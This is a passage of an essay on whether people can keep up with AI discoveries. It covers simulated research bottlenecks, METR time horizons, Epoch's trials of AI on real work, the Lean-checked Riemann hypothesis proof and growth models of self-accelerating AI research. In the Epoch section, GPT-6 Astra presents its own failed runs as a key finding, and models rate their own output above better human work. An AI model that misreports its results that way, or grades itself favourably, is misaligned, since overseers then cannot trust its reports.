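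Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in one version, as in work done entirely on a computer, and 100 units in another, as in a laboratory. The table gives the average time an agent needed to complete all the discoveries available to it.

| Agent | Fast tests (1 unit each) | Slow tests (100 units each) |
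|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chooser (β = 0.1) | 90 | 8,753 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

Slow tests made even the perfect chooser about 95 times slower, although the slow version's more complicated interactions between hypotheses may account for a little of the difference. With slow tests, the perfect chooser took ten times as long as an ordinary chooser with fast tests. If research works this way, AlphaGo Zero's learning speed came more from its simulator than from any skill in choosing what to try, and the program would lose most of that speed in a laboratory.

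The tenfold limit depends on the assumption that an ordinary agent makes the best choice one time in ten, a figure Luuk chose for illustration. He also tried an agent with a β of 0.0009. Compared with that agent, one with a β of 0.9 could be at most 1,000 times as fast, and it was 82 times as fast in the simulation with slow tests. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and it probably falls as problems get harder. For example, Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and no chemist picks the best one a tenth of the time. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how much faster than people a superhuman researcher would be.

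### Whether intelligence can make tests fewer or cheaper

The more important assumption is that a test takes the same amount of time no matter who designs it. Luuk calls this the model's strongest commitment. He argues that a new testing method is itself a hypothesis, which someone must check with slow experiments before relying on it.

A good researcher can often learn more from each test. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A laboratory that repeatedly mixes half of the remaining candidates and tests them together needs only 10. With a million samples, it needs 20 tests instead of about 500,000. The reduction therefore grows with the number of candidates, whereas Luuk writes that more informative experiments would reduce the number needed by a constant factor. The laboratory has no idea which sample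 is infected, so an agent can avoid many tests by designing good ones even when it has no skill at guessing the answer. Many hypotheses cannot be combined this neatly, but the example shows that the number of tests needed depends on how well the researcher plans them.

Tests can also become cheaper. Suppose that a project needs n successive tests of 100 days each, and that an agent can first spend 300 days developing an instrument that cuts each test to 10 days. The project then speeds up by a factor of

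100n / (300 + 10n)

This is 2.5 for 10 tests and 7.7 for 100. Luuk is right that the agent must run slow experiments to get the instrument, but it only has to do so once. He concedes that later tests could become much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein shape that might take months to measure by experiment. But DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured over about fifty years. In a field without such an archive, researchers would have to collect the data before they could train a similar system.

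Running tests side by side also saves time, and it reduces the advantage of intelligence. If an agent with a β of 0.1 runs 30 tests at once and its choices are independent, at least one will succeed about 96 per cent of the time. A rich but mediocre laboratory could therefore almost keep pace with a perfect chooser that ran one test at a time. But if each discovery depends on the last, ten discoveries would take either of them at least ten times as long as one test.

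Some experiments are also slow because they ask what happens over a long period. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to wait five years, unless an earlier sign, such as lower blood pressure, predicts the result well enough. Finding such a sign takes ingenuity, and confirming that it works takes at least one long trial. A more intelligent researcher could therefore make science much faster than Luuk's fixed test times allow, but it could not learn medicine from scratch in three days, the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

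### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress in human working time. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises. A simple curve of this kind is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

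where b sets the steepness. The system succeeds half the time when t equals h, which METR calls its 50 per cent time horizon. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the system completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour ones. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

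The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent. But if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

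Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are roughly equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on some of the earlier growth, but it matters less for the growth since March 2025, when horizons had already passed 30 minutes.

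These tasks are more like Go than most work is. METR designs them so that a person can start without knowing a project's history and a computer can score nearly all of them. METR acknowledges that real work is messier, and that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. These findings are compatible, because the number of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get better.

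### Tests on a research group's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The tasks included planning research and designing graphics, and the results were graded by the criteria Epoch uses for employees. The leading systems in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. A human employee would have had to revise or redo the work on every task.

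The systems did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that needed judgment. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A computer could have checked that the code ran, but the mistake was in interpreting the results.

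In the next round, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the rounds are comparable, one company's model gained 17 points within weeks and the other's gained nothing. Performance on open-ended work can therefore improve quickly, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether it has.

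Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for using a model's grades in place of the automatic score that open-ended work lacks. In Go, a program that overrates its own position still loses the game and learns from the loss. But a model that grades its own reports would reward the faults it misses, and further training would reinforce them.

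Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. People judge whether such a chart is clear, and no fixed rule scores it as a win or a loss, so this example shows that a model can reach a professional standard on at least simple open-ended work.

### Forecasting without self-play

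Forecasting gives stronger evidence that AI can do well where self-play is impossible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

The forecasting programs closed this gap using language models, which start with a great deal of human knowledge and can read far more news than a person has time for. They did not need to practice against themselves millions of times. AI can therefore match experts without the conditions Go provides, at least in forecasting.

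The tie doesn't show that forecasting programs will soon far surpass people, as AlphaGo Zero did. The timing fits Timothy B. Lee's suggestion that systems trained on human knowledge may level off near the best human performance, but it would also fit if the programs were passing that level as they continued to improve. Forecasts also eventually receive an exact score, while an organisation's strategy may have no agreed score even after ten years.

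### Why the barrier is mostly a lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities.

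The gap between what AI systems can do in tests and in real work can grow even if the delay between them stays constant. Suppose that AI systems can complete 33-hour tasks in tests but only one-hour tasks in real work, and that both figures double every 3.6 months. After one doubling, the gap grows from 32 hours to 64, but real work is still about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. If the delay were constant in this way, success on tests would be a sign of what AI could soon do in real work.

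The factor of 33 comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared estimates of time horizons at 80 per cent reliability with OpenAI's records of research tasks that its staff gave to AI agents. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons he found in the records. For Google the factor was 41. The exact factors are doubtful, because Naam extrapolated the estimates from other benchmark scores and the staff's choice of tasks may have affected the results. But he also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such estimates predict. If this continues, the delay will lengthen, though four months at one company are too short to establish a trend.

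There is no good reason to think the delay must last forever. People learn to judge an experiment or run a company without a simulator or an automatic score. They learn from teachers, examples and results that arrive slowly, and a machine can use all of these. Learning from teachers can bring a system roughly to their level. To get far beyond it in open-ended work, the system needs results from the world, because teachers can't reward a better plan if they don't recognise that it's better.

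Having to wait for results limits how fast a system can learn, however intelligent it is. It cannot see the five-year effects of a drug or a company's strategy in an afternoon, and it can make up for this only as far as earlier data or a good simulation allows. Machines could still become superhuman in such fields, but AlphaGo Zero's three days are a poor guide to how long that would take.

The same delay gives people time to catch up in understanding. If a trial of a machine's proposed treatment takes three years, doctors can spend those years studying why the machine chose it, and they will get the result as soon as the machine does. People have no such delay in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check a new result almost as soon as a machine produces it.

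## Whether mathematicians can follow the proofs AI found in 2026

Outside games, mathematics offers the best test of whether people can catch up, because the proof checker Lean can check whether a proof is valid about as reliably as the rules of Go determine who has won. But mathematicians also want to learn something from a proof, while a Go program only needs to win. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

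On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The post says that theoretical computer science progressed more that day than in the previous three decades combined, but that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it tried. The hardest case for human readers came six weeks later.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the route of its proof

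Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

extended to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard smooth estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees an error below about 1.1 million at that point, and an error that never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

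On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which governs primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with almost no comments, and no paper explained it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge acknowledged he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

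Alpöge published a four-page note about the ideas, but specialists could not understand it. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note read as if "written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Volunteers then worked out from the code how the proof works. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists already understood. The proof studies a sum over prime powers up to y, with its smooth part subtracted. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this sum, and the wave's height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. By y = 10^100, a wave with β = 0.6 has grown 10 billion times as much as one with β = 0.5.

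The hard estimate puts a ceiling on certain combinations of such sums. For any small ε, they stay below

y^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout some stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A wave with β above 1/2 would eventually break through this ceiling, so no zero lies to the right of 1/2. The zeta function also has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

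The new mathematics is in the proof of the ceiling. Maier traces it to a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this property. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different symmetry. The chain has about √x links for a sum up to x, so a sum over the first million numbers needs about a thousand links. A reader can therefore learn in an afternoon why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why the ceiling exists.

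### What the checks established

A proof can pass Lean's checks and still be worthless if, for example, the file defines "Riemann hypothesis" to mean that 1 = 1 and then proves that. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for the released proof.

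Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used a statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. The code must also compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. It must prove that exact statement and not an altered copy, which volunteers confirmed with two independent comparison tools. Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities announced "full confidence" in the result a day after its release.

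Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

Experts knew that Alpöge's proof was right but could not read it. By coincidence, on the day it was released, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Experts could follow this argument, but they did not know whether it was right. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

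Knowing that a theorem is true is already useful. Maier writes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. They caught up within a day in the sense that they could check and use what a machine found. To know why the hypothesis is true, they would have to understand the ideas behind the ceiling well enough to explain them and try them on other problems.

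### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which corresponds to the ceiling. It reduces this inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written.

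Other volunteers tried to shrink the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it and the rest builds tools, many of them established theories not yet in Mathlib. Deleting all the code that the final theorems did not use would have saved at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000, and both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six checking programs accepted it. Suppose that a person reads one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day. The original would take 16 years, the readable edition 104 days and the compact one 26 days. (Ten seconds is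 far too little for a hard line, so these are times for turning pages, not for learning.)

Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would convert to a paper of under 1,300 pages, assuming the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's written version. This estimate uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the length of that version. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code probably needs more explanation per line.

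On 27 November the computer scientist Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggested that an opaque AI proof may have a shorter, clearer equivalent. An AI may write out the same pattern repeatedly because it never named the pattern. Sernau's rewrite supports him on length, since reorganising the proof shortened it further than deleting could. It also shows that length is a limited measure of clarity, because the edition for human readers is four times as long as the compact one.

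On 2 December, Olga Holtz built on Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide with a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). She considers a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. The derivation still needs an arithmetic bound, which she says she does not derive.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines | nothing |
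| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | the main inequality |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code, readable edition | 300,000 lines | nothing |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code, compact edition | 76,000 lines | nothing |
| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | a short paper | the arithmetic bound |

Every complete version is code, and the versions in ordinary mathematical prose leave out the hardest part. But twelve days is very little time. Experts took about three years to write out in full the proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman posted in 2002 and 2003, even though he was a person writing for other people. Mathematicians want to understand the new proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

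How easily mathematicians can follow a proof depends partly on how it is written up. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge had worked on all three, with heavy use of AI. The most digested was a proof that an idealised fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, which Alpöge and two other mathematicians had written up for human readers. The paper on a similar result for fluids with friction had a clear strategy but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was the least digested.

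### Results that experts simplified within days

Theoretical computer scientists caught up much faster with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had already weakened the complexity objection to an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced an algorithm in late October 2026 whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of

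n · log log n / √(log n)

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. But it shrinks extremely slowly: with natural logarithms, and ignoring constants, it is 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100. Nobody will solve practical problems this way, so the result is valuable almost entirely for what it teaches.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof by 28 October. They made the task easier by not trying for the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. People had failed to find any refutation for 27 years, but experts could explain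 one within days, so the discovery difficulty was very high and the transmission difficulty, at least for experts, was low.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a two-year-old draft saying it is widely believed that no method has a smaller exponent. An internal Anthropic model proved that one does. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof, and their October 2026 paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even ignoring overheads. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

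Strengthening a result is better evidence of understanding than rewriting it, because the new part cannot be copied from the machine. Go professionals gave similar evidence when they played well in positions they had never studied.

Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers also re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). The method needs about n^2.25 operations for matrices with n rows and n columns, down from the about n^2.37 that decades of human work had reached.

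These successes may not be typical. Each result was famous, so experts had strong reasons to set aside other work and study it. If each of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October took an expert a month to understand, that release alone would require about 60 years of expert time. A few hundred experts could divide the work, but only if enough of them were interested. The three results also came from a field where a short argument can settle a big question. The Riemann proof draws on several branches of number theory, and few people know all of them. To simplify it, someone would have to shorten the material from every branch or show how to avoid it. The Riemann case is closer to what Borretti's lifetime argument predicts, though twelve days of evidence cannot confirm that argument.

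### How much of the catching up was AI's work

Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and its shortened version, and three companies' systems helped Rubinstein explain the proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas in their paper are their own. But they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, and they call it "invaluable" for trying out definitions and approaches. Fortnow does not mention whether O'Donnell or Kintali used AI.

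Understanding gained with this help is still real. A student who learns calculus from a teacher understands calculus, and Roycroft's knowledge of chess endings was his own even though a computer had supplied the examples. If Pass can now explain without ChatGPT why the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails, he has caught up in that sense.

These cases are evidence that people using current AI systems can understand some machine discoveries within days or weeks, but not that people could do so alone. In practice, what people can understand with AI help is what matters, as long as the systems remain available and will explain the discoveries. The cases also support Borretti's expectation that AI will teach better than people do.

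A machine's explanation can also be wrong even when its proof is right. In September, OpenAI announced a result about fluids, with a written proof and a Lean version. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that showed the two did not correspond, so a mathematician who studied the written proof would not have learned the argument that Lean checked. Rubinstein's guide is more helpful to readers because it marks which steps it takes from the Lean code and which it has not proved. But someone still has to compare each explanation with the code, because comparison tools can match theorems but not ideas.

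Human understanding is easier to test in Go, because professionals play their matches without a program's help. Mathematics has had no similar test, because until recently a proof was good evidence that its author understood it.

### Whether an unreadable proof is enough

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematics needs more than logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding anything. It also needs intelligible proofs, whose ideas people can grasp and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of its key ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's September result an answer but not yet a solution, and compare it to the number 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

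They do not think intelligibility is enough either. Thurston once announced a major theorem in geometry with incomplete proofs, and critics complained that it had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others in the field. They think a genuine proof has to satisfy both notions.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply this to Alpöge's result. They value proof partly because a reader can in principle check it without taking anyone's word. Seventeen million lines seem too many for that, but Rubinstein checked the result himself, using a university's computers and at least two checking programs. He had to trust the programs, but a mathematician who cites a long human proof usually trusts other people, who make more mistakes.

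De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians still lack, but "empty" is too strong. The theorem follows from the axioms, so Alpöge's code is a proof in the ordinary logical sense, and it immediately turned many conditional results into theorems. It also gave Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz something to explain, and perhaps an unreadable proof is most useful as a starting point for a readable one.

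Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is happy with that prospect. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes his thought experiment about a library in which superintelligent machines have already written every possible proof. People could never add a new one, but Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work. "The job now is to try to understand things," he says, so his own job would not change. The crowd in Cambridge suggests he is right that mathematicians would be eager to read the proofs. The thought experiment leaves open whether they could follow the ones they most wanted to understand, and Borretti disputes that they could.

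Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao had expected part of this difficulty in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They write that AI separates the ability to prove theorems from the reasoning people need to discover and understand them. They also describe a "smell test", the impression experienced mathematicians form of an argument before checking it. That impression depends partly on whether the argument makes clear where the difficulty lies and what overcomes it. If it does, small errors are easier to repair and readers can see where else the method might work. Alpöge's note failed the smell test badly, but his theorem was correct. Mathematicians can therefore no longer rely on the test to decide what deserves their attention, at least where a Lean proof exists.

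Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expected the Riemann proof to stand because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available. Torres reports that Aaronson also thought extracting the proof's ideas would take years. The code became more than 200 times shorter within five days, but his forecast was about the ideas, and the hardest ones still have no readable account.

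Some mathematicians worry less about whether people can understand AI proofs than about whether anyone will try. In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to a famous problem about fluids could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers already simulate fluids well without the theorem, so most of its value would lie in the methods people develop while trying to prove it. Bessis gives a small human example. He once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it, and later realised that his claim had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up.

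The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not gone unread so far, but that is the most famous problem in mathematics. Lesser results from October may go unread. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that universities should give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. This would reward explanation, which remains scarce. But people would have to judge the explanations, because no program can check whether an explanation is good the way Lean checks whether a proof is valid.

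### A conference that asks authors to explain

Institutions have started to ask authors whether they understand their own work. According to Quanta Magazine, Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

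The conference's experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a poor one somewhat damages their reputations. Each must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

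The rules don't restrict the use of AI and are meant to test what the author has learned, which suits the cases of Mazor and Pass and of Rubinstein well. But a video is a weaker test than a Go match, because authors can rehearse it, possibly with a script from an AI system, and nobody can interrupt them with a question. Live questioning would reveal more, but even twenty minutes for each of the 1,665 submissions would take 555 hours.

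## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

A mathematician can study a finished proof for years because the proof does not change. People trying to keep up with AI systems may not have that time if each system helps its developers build the next one sooner. Economists and philosophers have worked out the conditions under which this feedback would accelerate, but whether those conditions hold depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

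### A growth equation for AI research

Let A stand for the capability of the best AI systems. The simplest model of the feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability grows, k sets the initial speed, and r describes how much present capability adds to further progress. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The percentage falls over time if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

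Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After t years, A is (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With r = 1.5, capability becomes infinite after two years, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He takes the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must dominate before then, though the model may be quite accurate until that point. After six months, the highest of the three curves is only 14 per cent above the lowest, much less than the possible error in METR's time horizons.

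To find out what r might be, researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 (Benjamin Jones, who studied the patents, is a different economist):

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the exponent of A is below 1, so technology grows slower than exponentially when L is constant. Keeping the growth rate constant requires more and more researchers.

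AI could supply them. Let A now measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so that a fixed stock of computers, C, can run CA researchers' worth of AI. If AI does all the research, CA takes the place of L:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce and also makes the next ideas harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra workers then more than make up for the extra difficulty. Bostrom's comparison of optimisation power with recalcitrance has the same form, but researchers can at least try to estimate λ and β.

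Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, report that Chan and colleagues used central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, r is 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine take about 17 months, and infinitely many would take 19 months. After nine doublings, efficiency is growing about 11 times as fast as at the start.

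A λ above 1 is odd, since it means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. This may not matter much, because past growth can mainly be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, and a lower estimate of λ would usually come with a lower estimate of β. The ratio is above 1 if and only if r is above 1, so many researchers estimate the ratio instead of r.

### Solomonoff's doublings and Ord's generation time

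The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion of this kind in 1985. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI researchers take over the work of keeping this going. After the first doubling, they run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each time for the total time to be finite. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the singularity never arrives.

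Ord built on this to separate how much each round of improvement adds from the round's generation time. Suppose that round n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to capability. He proves that there is a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. However large the gains, capability stays finite if the rounds don't get shorter. Suppose that every round takes three months and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year, but it is finite after every round. In the corresponding growth equation without rounds, with r = 2, capability would become infinite after three months.

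Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Ord shows that this can happen even without separate rounds, if capability A follows the equation dA/dt = A ln A. Starting from 2, capability is then 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, but it never becomes infinite. Few growth equations behave like this, but rapidly growing gains usually produce this result when rounds have a minimum length. Li and colleagues found something similar when they added a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. With a delay of three months and the values from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system could then go from 100 times the starting level to 10,000 times in one such period, and to 100 million times in the next.

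Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

People could fall behind even without a singularity. Ord points out that research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year. In Benjamin Jones's data, the age at first patent rose by 0.066 years per year. Suppose other fields sped up as much as AI research, and the path to the frontier lengthened by ten times that amount, or 0.66 years per year. A student eight years from the frontier would then need about 24 years to reach it instead of nine.

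An infinite value of A would not necessarily mean infinite intelligence. Many of these models describe efficiency, which Ord distinguishes from intelligence, and he doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at work that has no clear way to score the results. Some measures can also become infinite after only a small improvement. A program that fails once in 100 tasks attempts 100 tasks per failure. If it stops failing, that number becomes infinite, but its success rate has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests.

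### Estimates of the returns to research

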